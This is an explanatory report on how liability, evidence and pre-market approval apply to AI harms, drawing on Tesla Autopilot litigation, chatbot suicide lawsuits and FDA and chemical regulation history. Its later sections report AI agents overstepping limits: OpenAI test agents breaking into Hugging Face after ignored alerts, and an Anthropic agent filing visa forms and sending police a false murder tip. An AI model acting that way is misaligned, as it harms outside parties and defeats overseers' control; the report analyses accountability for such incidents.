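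The claimants were preparing to go to trial without the car's data snapshot of the crash. In August 2024, they obtained the car's control units from the Florida Highway Patrol, which still had them five years after the crash. They hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who recovers data from damaged Teslas. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot unit to see what it held, but he objected. An engineer who testified for the claimants explained that starting the unit can trigger updates that put the data at risk. Working from a copy, the hacker found the snapshot within minutes, along with proof that Tesla had received it moments after the crash.

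The claimants asked Judge Beth Bloom to rule against Tesla without a trial, or at least to treat it as proven that Autopilot was dangerously defective. She refused both in the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). Tesla admitted that the data had been on its servers all along, but said that searches under the car's identification numbers had missed it. Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data or tried to destroy it on purpose. The claimants also had the data by then, with three months left to prepare for trial. She ordered Tesla to pay the legal and expert fees they had incurred in recovering it.

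Some of the evidence suggests otherwise. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, an engineer on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably acted to delete the copy in Tesla's central database. A technician who had examined the car's units for the police in 2019 said he never switched on the one holding the snapshot, but Tesla withdrew his account. Tesla's lawyer said the company had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper.

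Once the claimants had recovered the data, they could no longer show that its absence had damaged their case, but without it they would have struggled to prove that Tesla ever received it. Greentheonly says he could not repeat the recovery after a crash today, because Tesla is tightening access to the data.

### What the jury decided

The snapshot did not settle who was to blame. A video made from it shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. Tesla's lawyer told the jury this proved that McGee could have reacted in time if he had been watching the road. The claimants' lawyer said it proved that the car had detected the danger and failed to warn him.

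At 62 miles an hour a car covers 91 feet a second, so a car 170 feet away is less than two seconds from impact. The claimants also argued that radar data in the car's logs would show that it detected the parked Chevrolet from more than 350 feet, nearly four seconds away. A driver who takes a second and a half to react and then brakes hard needs about 250 to 300 feet to stop, so a warning at 350 feet might have been enough. At 170 feet, only automatic braking could have prevented the crash or made it much less severe.

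The claimants relied partly on the sensors, though one of their own experts stopped short of saying that the emergency brakes should have come on. Their main argument was that Autopilot's design led drivers to rely on it too much, because Tesla let them use it on roads it was not meant for and did too little to check that they were paying attention. McGee testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. The design argument did not require anyone to explain how Autopilot's software turned camera images into decisions. In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Bloom held that the evidence was enough for a jury to find that the design was probably a substantial cause of the crash, even if McGee was also to blame.

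Causation was still the weakest part of the case. Another expert for the claimants conceded that she could not know whether McGee would have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot. Other drivers had run the same stop sign without using Autopilot.

The claimants also alleged a manufacturing defect, although they had no evidence that McGee's car differed from Tesla's intended design. They asked Bloom to leave the question open because the technology was new and complex, and experts had not yet worked out how to classify mistakes in AI software. She dismissed the claim, holding that the complexity of AI did not relieve them of their burden of proof. Her ruling gives little support to claimants who want a court to shift the burden simply because a system is opaque.

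Tesla would have found it hard to argue that the accident was unforeseeable. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot impose rules, recommended that six carmakers, including Tesla, limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to check that drivers are paying attention. Tesla did not respond. Its own records showed that McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in the three months he owned the car. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and switched Autopilot on again. A survey Tesla commissioned in Germany also found that 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself. In its defence, Tesla argued that the danger of not watching the road was so obvious that nobody needed a warning, which comes close to saying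 that the accident was foreseeable.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible for the crash. The jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed.

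The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, contends that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. Florida law judges a product by the state of the art when it was made. The brief argues that limits on where Autopilot works, cameras that watch the driver, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane were not standard at the time, and that such braking could have made cars stop for hazards that weren't there. The argument is fair for braking but less convincing for the other two features, because the NTSB had already recommended limits on use and better monitoring of drivers.

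The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also support Tesla. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, they want the appeals court to throw out the judgment or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, which would leave Tesla owing about $170 million. The chamber's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

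Someone familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data probably had a "significant impact on the verdict". If so, the jurors informally held the missing data against the company, which Bloom had declined to do by order.

### Recorders and missing evidence

Many cars have an event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of data from around the time of a crash, such as speed and braking. A basic recorder would show that McGee was pressing the accelerator, but not that the car's cameras had detected a pedestrian. Investigators need that kind of information when software does some of the driving.

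Regulators knew of this gap before the Key Largo crash. Fortune (2018) reported that the NTSB and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car-safety regulator, had discussed a standard for recording data from automated cars and making it readily available. The regulator replied that it was working on a standard with industry groups and would rely on voluntary guidance until it was ready. Meanwhile, investigators of the fatal Uber collision in Arizona depended on Uber for the car's data.

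If a party withholds or destroys evidence, a jury may draw an *adverse inference*, that is, assume the evidence would have hurt that party's case. For a claimant who lacks the developer's logs, this can be nearly as useful as having them.

Federal courts limit the penalties for losing electronic records. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies only if a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve records it should have kept for an expected lawsuit, and the lost records cannot be restored or replaced. Even then, a judge may tell jurors to presume the records were unfavorable to that party only if it meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in its *Order Granting-in-Part Motion for Sanctions for Spoliation* (2016) that the rules "do not demand perfection".

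This leaves a large gap for rare AI failures. Suppose a developer deletes all conversations after 30 days, and a user realises after six months that an assistant's advice made her ill. The developer had no reason to expect a lawsuit over one ordinary-looking session, so it had no duty to keep the record, and she gets no adverse inference. The rule discourages a company from destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but doesn't stop it from deciding long before then to keep no logs.

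Courts do act when they find that a company deliberately obstructed a case. In October 2025, a Florida state judge found that Tesla had shown "deliberate disregard" for two 2023 orders to hand over evidence (CleanTechnica, 2025). Tesla had produced 123,000 pages of testing documents only four days before the hearing. The family of a 19-year-old woman killed in a crash has also asked a Florida court for sanctions that would end the case in the family's favour, according to Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*. The family says Tesla repeatedly refused to hand over records of tests in which objects struck the underside of its cars.

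### When the conversation survives

Families who sue over a chatbot can often show what it did from the start of a case, because its messages may still be on the user's phone or in their account. They have more difficulty showing that the chatbot's design was defective and caused the harm.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the Character.AI chatbot app, in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. Her case concerned how the company built the product as well as what the chatbot wrote. In testimony to the U.S. Senate, Garcia (2025) criticised a memory feature that she said captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

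In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, as Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reported. At that stage a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish what the app did to Setzer. The judge treated the app as a product, which allowed a product liability claim over defects in the app but not over the ideas its characters expressed. That distinction is easy to apply to a complaint about missing age checks or a memory feature, but harder to apply to a rare failure such as a wrong drug dose, where the harm comes from the content of one answer. A claimant would have to trace that answer to a flaw in how the developer trained or tested the system.

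In January 2026 Garcia settled with Character.AI, its two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired the founders, so no jury heard the case. The defendants also settled four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court filings disclosed no terms and contained no admission of liability (Fortune, 2026). The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

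In *Raine v. OpenAI*, both sides rely on the same transcripts, which cover months of conversations between ChatGPT and 16-year-old Adam Raine. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in August 2025 after he died by suicide. They allege that OpenAI's own moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that nothing stopped the conversations. OpenAI responded in November that the full history shows ChatGPT urging him to seek help more than 100 times. It attributed his death partly to misuse and "unforeseeable use" of the product.

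These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes them. But if its software did flag the messages as they arrived, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen this use. The transcripts are less helpful on causation, because they can show that a chatbot encouraged someone or tried to dissuade him, but not what he would have done without it.

The same conversations can lead to more than one lawsuit. In *Lyons v. OpenAI*, the estate of a man who killed his mother and himself claims that ChatGPT drove him to it, while his mother's estate is suing in state court. Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025) records that a federal judge let the son's estate's case go ahead in April 2026 because the judge doubted that the state case would resolve it.

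### Nine weeks of warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI test went beyond their intended limits and broke into outside systems. The main victim was Hugging Face, whose platform more than 18 million software developers use. Nobody disputes that the agents did this, so the argument is about whether OpenAI should have stopped them earlier. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, assembled a timeline from OpenAI's own disclosures.

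| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A team at OpenAI saw agents using the internet in ways the rules did not allow | Left the work running |
| 27 June | A security monitoring tool raised an alert | Staff advised that there was no need to stop |
| 5 July | Another alert revealed a serious breach inside the test environment | Made partial fixes and resumed the work on 7 July |
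| 10–16 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which announced the breach on 16 July | Kept the research models running |
| 19–20 July | After a further alert, OpenAI confirmed that its models were involved | Shut down the research models on 23 July and stopped training and use on 25 July |
| 29 July | OpenAI found one last copy of a model still active | Ended the 64-day sequence |

The break-in began 45 days after the first warning sign and three days after OpenAI restarted the work. An injured person rarely has such detailed evidence of what a developer knew and when. This evidence exists because OpenAI monitored its systems and published an account afterwards. If a developer did no monitoring, it would receive no alerts, and an injured person could not show that it had ignored them.

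On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. It alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime and unfair-competition laws, partly by running hacking tests without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. LASST wants a court order against further unauthorised access and does not ask for damages. It claims that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI called the incident serious but the lawsuit "completely without merit" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The complaint also cites AB 316, a California law that bars a company from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm autonomously.

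LASST chose a claim that is harder to prove than carelessness, because it has to show what people at OpenAI knew. The alerts should help. LASST's right to sue is less certain. Hugging Face is not a party to the case, and LASST says it was harmed because it diverted staff time and money to deal with the incident. The court could dismiss the suit for lack of standing without considering whether OpenAI should have stopped the test.

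Public authorities don't have to show that they were harmed before they investigate. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology. He is also asking the appeal court to erase the verdict against Tesla.

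### Rogue agents or ordinary failures

Much of the public discussion calls the agents "rogue" or "misaligned", meaning they pursued goals their developer did not intend. Nguyen and colleagues object that this makes the incident sound like something nobody could have controlled, which is the defence a company would want. They attribute the incident to ordinary failures of technical and operational safeguards. People at OpenAI set the goals, loosened the rules for some of the work, and decided to continue after each alert. Nguyen and colleagues argue that an investigation that starts by asking why the model behaved as it did may never get to those decisions.

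They are most convincing about what happened from 5 July. By then OpenAI had found a serious breach in its test environment, and it chose to restart within two days. A manager in that position didn't need to predict which company the agents would attack to see that they might attack one. The argument is weaker for 26 May. Most people would not have concluded from a few instances of unauthorised internet access that some 700 agents would later break into another company's servers. But OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack, so even a small breach of the rules deserved more attention than it would have in a test of translation, for example.

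Both descriptions can also be true, since a developer can be careless in failing to contain an agent that does something the developer never intended.

Nguyen and colleagues write that no evidence suggests the agents were beyond control. That may be true, but they acknowledge that nearly everything known comes from a few documents, mainly by OpenAI, Hugging Face, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. The METR and Redwood report did not assess how well the safeguards worked, how far the breach went, or how well OpenAI investigated it. Until a court or regulator obtains OpenAI's internal records, outsiders have to judge the company's conduct largely from its own account.

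### Incidents found in old logs

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its internal research agents had tried to fill in visa applications on U.S. State Department forms and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Kahn (2026) reports in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that neither incident did much harm. The agent left some of the visa fields blank, so nobody processed the applications, and the police system flagged the tip as spam. Anthropic apparently learned of both incidents months later, while searching its logs.

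Anthropic used the logs to establish what had happened, but nobody had been reading them closely enough to notice at the time. If the police had arrested someone because of the tip, the suspect would have had no reason to think an AI system was responsible, and Anthropic could not have told them.

The White House responded by ordering Anthropic and other leading AI companies to immediately disclose any known incidents of this kind and help the affected organisations repair the damage. Kahn writes that the Trump administration had previously relied on voluntary commitments, and that this was the closest it had come to imposing a requirement on AI developers.

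An order to disclose only known incidents favours companies that have not looked for any. Anthropic had something to report because it kept logs and searched them, but a company that did neither could comply by reporting nothing. Requiring companies to search their logs as well would remove that advantage. Companies would also need to report how much their agents had been used, so that incidents could be compared with use, as car crashes are compared with miles driven. Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of possible cases of problematic behaviour by agents, but doesn't give the total number of tasks.

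Anthropic itself has warned that liability for such incidents also remains an open legal question, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*.

### What never reaches a verdict

Settlements keep many of the most informative cases from reaching a verdict. Before the Key Largo verdict, Tesla had won two trials over alleged design flaws and settled at least four other cases. The verdict brought its record to one loss in three trials. If all four settled claims would have succeeded at trial, Tesla would have lost five of seven cases, and if none would have, it would have lost only one. The public record does not show where in that range the true figure lies. Garcia's case also ended before anyone had to prove what caused her son's death. By October 2026 Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy, as Kahn notes, so even a large verdict might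 have been difficult to collect.

Cases that reach a jury are unusual. Fortune (2025) reported before the Key Largo trial that courts often dismiss suits over Tesla crashes, or Tesla settles them. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family say they turned down "a lot of money" because they wanted the public to know what Tesla had done. They also had a death that nobody could overlook, a car that the police had kept, and lawyers willing to pay for a forensic search. A person with a mild overdose and a deleted conversation has no comparable evidence and probably no lawyer.

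Most rare failures may never lead to a complaint. Take the AI assistant that gives dangerous advice ten times a day, or about 3,650 times a year. Suppose one affected user in a hundred suspects the assistant, one in ten of those sues, and one lawsuit in ten ends in a verdict. The assistant's court record would then include only about one failure every three years.

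## Drug and chemical rules that make the seller prove safety before sale

Courts usually act only after somebody has been hurt. The alternative is to make the seller prove a product is safe before selling it, as American drug makers have had to do since 1938. Their experience shows the drawbacks of such a rule and how a regulator handles harms too rare for any trial to detect.

### The deaths behind the 1938 Act

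In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company developed a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating AI, recounts that the company's laboratory checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance. The company then shipped 633 crates around the country without testing the liquid for toxicity. The solvent was diethylene glycol, a compound used as antifreeze. It killed 105 patients, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage*, a history of the episode.

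The law did not require toxicity tests. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the bottles only because Massengill had labeled the product an "elixir", which wrongly implied that it contained alcohol. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no grounds to act.

FDA Consumer's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981) explains that the deaths hastened the passage of a new drug law Congress had argued over for years. Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a manufacturer had to prove to the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. But the agency had only 60 days to object, and if it did nothing, the drug could go on sale, so a reviewer's indecision still favoured the manufacturer.

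### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

In 1960, Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, and each new submission restarted the FDA's 60-day review period. Meanwhile, doctors in Germany and Australia discovered that the drug caused severe malformations in babies whose mothers had taken it. Thalidomide caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

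The 1938 Act kept thalidomide from being sold in the United States, but only because a reviewer was stubborn. The act did much less to control drugs that companies handed out for testing. About 20,000 Americans took thalidomide in what amounted to an unregulated trial, and 17 affected babies were born in the country.

Under the 1962 Kefauver-Harris amendments, a drug could no longer go on sale just because the FDA had not objected. The agency now had 180 days to evaluate an application and had to approve the drug before it could be sold. This gave the maker the burden of persuasion as well as the burden of production. The FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* explains that makers also had to show "substantial evidence" that the drug worked for its stated use and report serious side effects after approval.

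Substantial evidence means adequate and well-controlled studies from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the claimed effect. The FDA traditionally asked for two such trials. If each uses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, a useless drug will appear to beat a placebo in both trials about once in 1,600 attempts. The law sets no comparable number for safety. It requires tests "by all methods reasonably applicable" and leaves the FDA to judge whether the results are good enough.

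Requiring proof of effectiveness would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because the drug was an effective sedative. But a regulator can't decide how much risk is acceptable without knowing how much good a drug does.

### What each trial phase has to show

A company first tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals. It then tells the FDA how it plans to test the drug on people, and the agency has 30 days to stop the human tests. Later stages of these tests involve more and more people.

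| Stage | Typical number of people | What the company must find out |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 20 to 100, usually healthy volunteers | Which doses people tolerate, and how the body handles the drug |
| Phase II | Up to several hundred patients | Whether the drug seems to work, at what dose, and with what common side effects |
| Phase III | About 300 to 3,000 patients | Whether it works better than a placebo or as well as an existing treatment, and what less common harms it causes |
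| Phase IV, after approval | Often thousands | What happens over longer periods and in patients the trials left out |

The company and the FDA agree in advance on the *end points*, the outcomes that will count as success. This stops the company from searching the results for whichever measure happened to improve. As the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) explains, a surrogate end point such as tumour shrinkage can stand in for one that takes years to observe. The company then submits its trial data and manufacturing records, and the FDA does its own analysis, which sometimes contradicts the company's.

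### What a trial of 3,000 patients can miss

The calculation behind the rule of three applies to patients as well as to AI sessions.

| True rate of a reaction | Chance of at least one case among 3,000 patients | Cases if 10 million people take the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 100 |

Even these figures are generous. If half the patients take a placebo, the chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 reaction falls to 78 percent.

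Doctors can also see a case of harm without recognising that a drug caused it. Thalidomide's malformations were so unusual that doctors noticed the pattern from relatively few births. A drug that causes more heart attacks is much harder to catch, because people have heart attacks anyway. Suppose 1 percent of patients would normally have one during a trial, and the drug raises that to 1.5 percent. With 1,500 patients in each group, the expected totals would be 15 heart attacks without the drug and about 22 with it, and the trial would have less than a one-in-four chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Yet among 10 million users, the drug would cause 50,000 additional heart attacks.

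AI can cause both kinds of harm. A lethal dose in a transcript is easy to recognise once somebody reads it. If long conversations with a chatbot slightly raised the risk of suicide, researchers couldn't establish that from any single transcript. They would have to compare large groups of users with similar people who didn't use the chatbot.

Since no trial can rule out rare harm, the FDA approves a drug if it judges that the known benefits outweigh the known and likely risks. It then watches for harm through reports from doctors, patients and companies, searches of health records, and further studies. If these reveal a serious problem, the agency can seek a stronger warning or take the drug off the market.

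### Vioxx

Merck's painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, shows how slowly a drug's risks can come to light under these rules. The FDA approved it in 1999 after trials in which about 5,000 people took it without an apparent increase in heart attacks. In 2000 a trial called VIGOR gave about 8,000 arthritis patients either Vioxx or an older painkiller, naproxen. Vioxx caused fewer serious stomach problems, but 20 of its users had heart attacks, compared with 4 of those taking naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart, but the trial had no placebo group and so could not show whether this was true.

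Vioxx stayed on sale, and the FDA and Merck did not agree on a new label until April 2002. In September 2004, a trial of 2,586 people, testing whether Vioxx prevented bowel growths, provided the missing comparison with a placebo. Forty-six people taking Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 taking the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug, which about 20 million Americans had taken by then. Graham and colleagues (2005), in a study of health records led by an FDA scientist, estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease.

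This harm wasn't rare. In the final trial, Vioxx caused about one extra cardiovascular event for every 140 people who took it for a year. The harm went unproven for so long partly because the burden of proof shifted after approval. Merck would have had to explain an excess of heart attacks before the drug was approved, but afterwards, in practice, the FDA needed a convincing case to act.

The AI Now Institute finds that the FDA's power drops sharply once a product is on the market. In 2007 Congress allowed the agency to order further studies and label changes, but companies can still be slow to comply. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a review of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. A developer that promises to study its AI system after release has the same reason to delay,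 because it already has the regulator's approval.

### Approval does not end liability

*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) concerned Diana Levine, a Vermont musician who went to a clinic with a migraine. A physician assistant injected the nausea drug Phenergan in a way that let it enter an artery. Levine developed gangrene, and surgeons amputated her forearm. The drug's FDA-approved label warned of the danger but did not forbid that method of injection. A jury awarded Levine $7.4 million.

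Wyeth argued that federal approval of the label barred her claim under state law. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, 6–3. It held that a manufacturer remains responsible for its label, and that Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for permission. To avoid liability, Wyeth needed clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected a stronger warning, and it had none. The court observed that manufacturers have "superior access to information about their drugs", especially as new risks emerge after approval, and Wyeth already knew of at least 20 similar amputations.

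Continuing liability gives a company a reason to act on what it learns after approval, when the regulator has less power over it. The AI Now Institute points out that lawsuits can also force companies to disclose records that the regulator never saw. Merck won most of the Vioxx cases that went to trial, but in 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the rest. Vaccines are an exception, because a separate compensation scheme replaces most lawsuits.

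### Fewer drugs, and later ones

The best-known attack on the 1962 amendments is by the economist Sam Peltzman. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), he found that the number of new drugs fell from roughly 40 a year before the amendments to about 16 after. A statistical model fitted to the earlier years, based mainly on the size of the drug market, predicted almost no fall. Peltzman also examined how sales and prices changed after doctors gained experience with each drug. He concluded that ineffective drugs had not been a large problem before 1962 and that the amendments cost patients about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on medicines.

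Peltzman's comparison of before and after could not separate the law's effect from that of other changes in those years. The number of new drugs had already been falling since the late 1950s, and thalidomide had made companies and doctors everywhere more cautious. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) used Britain as a comparison. From the start to the end of the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the British fall measures what would have happened anyway, the American rules roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug, which is a large effect but much smaller than Peltzman's method implied.

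An FDA review also provides evidence against his view that doctors were already weeding out useless drugs. After 1962 the agency had outside experts review medicines it had previously cleared for safety alone. By 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Some of these may have worked, since the FDA counted a product as ineffective if its maker lacked adequate evidence, but the makers had been selling them for decades without that evidence.

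Other critics focused on delay, which they called the "drug lag". William Wardell (1973) compared new medicines in the United States and Britain from 1962 to 1971. Of the drugs that reached both countries, about twice as many arrived first in Britain as in the United States. Nearly four times as many drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States. This count treats every missing drug as a loss. One drug missing from the United States was practolol, a heart drug that British patients could get from 1970. It damaged some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it a few years later.

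The lag later disappeared even though the burden of proof did not change. From 1992, companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA agreed to review deadlines. Downing and colleagues (2012) found that, among new medicines approved in both the United States and Europe from 2001 to 2010, about 64 percent reached the American market first. Much of the old delay therefore came from slow review, which more funding can fix. The years of trials before an application are a more lasting source of delay.

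Faster decisions seem to have done more good than harm. Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster reviews saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while patients lost at most 56,000 to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. But Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. Their finding is based on a small number of withdrawals, and FDA researchers disputed it. If true, it suggests that a deadline can weaken the burden of proof by pushing reviewers to approve a drug while they still have doubts.

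### The information that approval produces

Test results are valuable to doctors, patients and other companies, although Peltzman treated testing mainly as a cost. The legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, whose work the AI Now Institute discusses, argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until a regulator gave companies a reason to find out.

A regulator's records can reveal failed drug trials that medical journals omit or misreport. Turner and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's records of 74 antidepressant trials with what journals had published about them. The FDA judged 38 trials positive, and researchers published 37 of those. Of the other 36, they published three as negative and 11 as if they were positive, and left 22 unpublished. In the journals, 94 percent of the trials appeared to have succeeded, compared with 51 percent in the FDA's assessment. The companies had run all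 these trials, but outsiders could see the failures only because the companies had registered the trials with the FDA and given it the results.

An AI developer that publishes its own safety tests can likewise leave out those with unfavorable results. Requiring it to register each test before running it would make such omissions much harder, even if a regulator had no power to refuse approval.

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a veto. They argue that the veto itself leads companies to test more than they otherwise would, because the regulator is harder to satisfy than their own managers. A drug company also earns most from its newest products, so it depends on future approvals and has a reason to keep the regulator's trust. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a former FDA chief counsel says that companies want the agency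 to understand their technology because they bear the burden of proof. Under allocation 1, where the claimant proves everything, a developer gains nothing by explaining its system to outsiders.

### Chemicals with and without data

Industrial chemicals provide a comparison, because the United States and the European Union assigned the burden differently.

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) let about 62,000 existing chemicals stay on sale. Companies had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new chemical, but they did not have to test it. To demand tests, the EPA generally had to show that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, which was difficult without tests. Cen and colleagues describe a similar Catch-22 for people seeking an AI company's records.

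The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that the EPA had required testing of fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals and had restricted only five chemicals or chemical groups. About 15 percent of notices for new chemicals included any health or safety test data.

Asbestos was one of the five. In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned most products containing it, and estimated that the ban would save about 200 lives over 13 years. A federal appeals court struck down most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), although nobody seriously disputed that asbestos causes cancer. The act required the EPA to choose the least burdensome way of controlling the risk, and the court held that the agency had not properly considered milder measures or justified the cost. The EPA had to support its rule with "substantial evidence",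 a phrase Congress had also used for drugs, but in drug law the company has to supply that evidence.

The EPA did not try to ban another existing chemical under that power for a quarter century. In 2016 Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement, made it easier for the EPA to order tests, and required it to decide on each new chemical before sale. In 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the last type of asbestos still in use in the United States.

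The European Union's REACH regulation, in force since 2007, follows the principle of "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical a year must register it with safety information, and larger quantities require more tests. By the final deadline for existing chemicals, in 2018, companies had registered 21,551 substances.

| Rule | What the company must do before sale | Who must justify a restriction | What happens to an untested product |
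|---|---|---|---|
| US drug law since 1962 | Prove safety and effectiveness | The company must justify approval | It stays off the market |
| REACH | Submit safety data | Usually the authorities | It stays off the market above one tonne a year |
| TSCA, 1976 to 2016 | Give notice of a new chemical | The EPA | It usually goes on sale |

REACH shifts the burden of production to the company but mostly leaves the burden of persuasion with the authorities. The exception is a list of 59 entries covering especially dangerous substances, which companies may use only with permission. REACH gets far more data than TSCA did and costs less than drug-style approval, but it gives companies less reason to make the data good. The European Chemicals Agency checks only that a registration is complete before accepting it. When it examined some registrations more closely in 2018, about three quarters lacked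 important safety information. The agency picks files that look weak for these checks, so the share among all registrations is probably lower.

This evidence shows that companies usually don't collect data when they can sell without it, and may submit poor data when they only have to submit it. It doesn't measure how many illnesses either law prevented.

### Where to put an approval gate for AI

Proposals for an "FDA for AI" disagree about what the regulator should approve. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, wants developers to get approval for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. It would add a second approval for high-risk uses. It argues that once a flawed model is inside thousands of products, the companies that built those products can't easily repair the model. The AI Now Institute thinks drug-style approval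 works best for a particular use, because nobody can list every possible harm from a general-purpose model in advance. It would require developers of general-purpose models to document them, including their training data.

For the pharmacy's assistant, the AI Now Institute has the better argument. A regulator could define an end point, such as how often the assistant recommends a dangerous dose, and compare the result with pharmacists' own rate. AI has an advantage over drugs here, since a developer can run millions of simulated sessions without putting patients at risk. For a model that can break into computers, the danger doesn't depend on one declared use, so approving each product separately would miss it.

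Approval before sale would also come too late to prevent some failures. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before there was a product to approve. Similarly, thalidomide reached 20,000 Americans while it was still under investigation. Carpenter and Ezell note that a failed drug usually sits harmlessly on a shelf, whereas someone could steal or misuse an unreleased model.

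*Certified Safe* would start earlier, following the pattern of aircraft certification. A developer planning a very large model would need permission before training it. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on a list of requirements and an experiment to test each. If the model passed, the regulator would specify how the developer could deploy it. The proposal acknowledges that a developer might secretly use a model internally, and that nobody yet has a complete list of requirements or reliable tests for them. Those last two gaps are serious because the regulator would rely on the tests to decide which models to veto.

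### What drugs have and AI lacks

Carpenter and Ezell point out that the FDA can combine the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule at the same dose. AI developers and their customers, however, can modify a model in countless ways, and each change may make the earlier evidence less relevant. Requiring a new trial for every update would delay even urgent safety fixes, but if no update needed one, the system in use could soon differ from the one approved.

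The FDA already faces this problem with medical devices that contain AI. It can approve a plan in which the maker lists the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. This approach works better for planned improvements, such as retraining a scanner on more images, than for changes with unexpected side effects. In KFF's *FDA Regulation and the Dynamic Nature of AI* (2026), former FDA official Brian Miller discusses the difficulty of applying a 1976 device law to technology that learns and changes.

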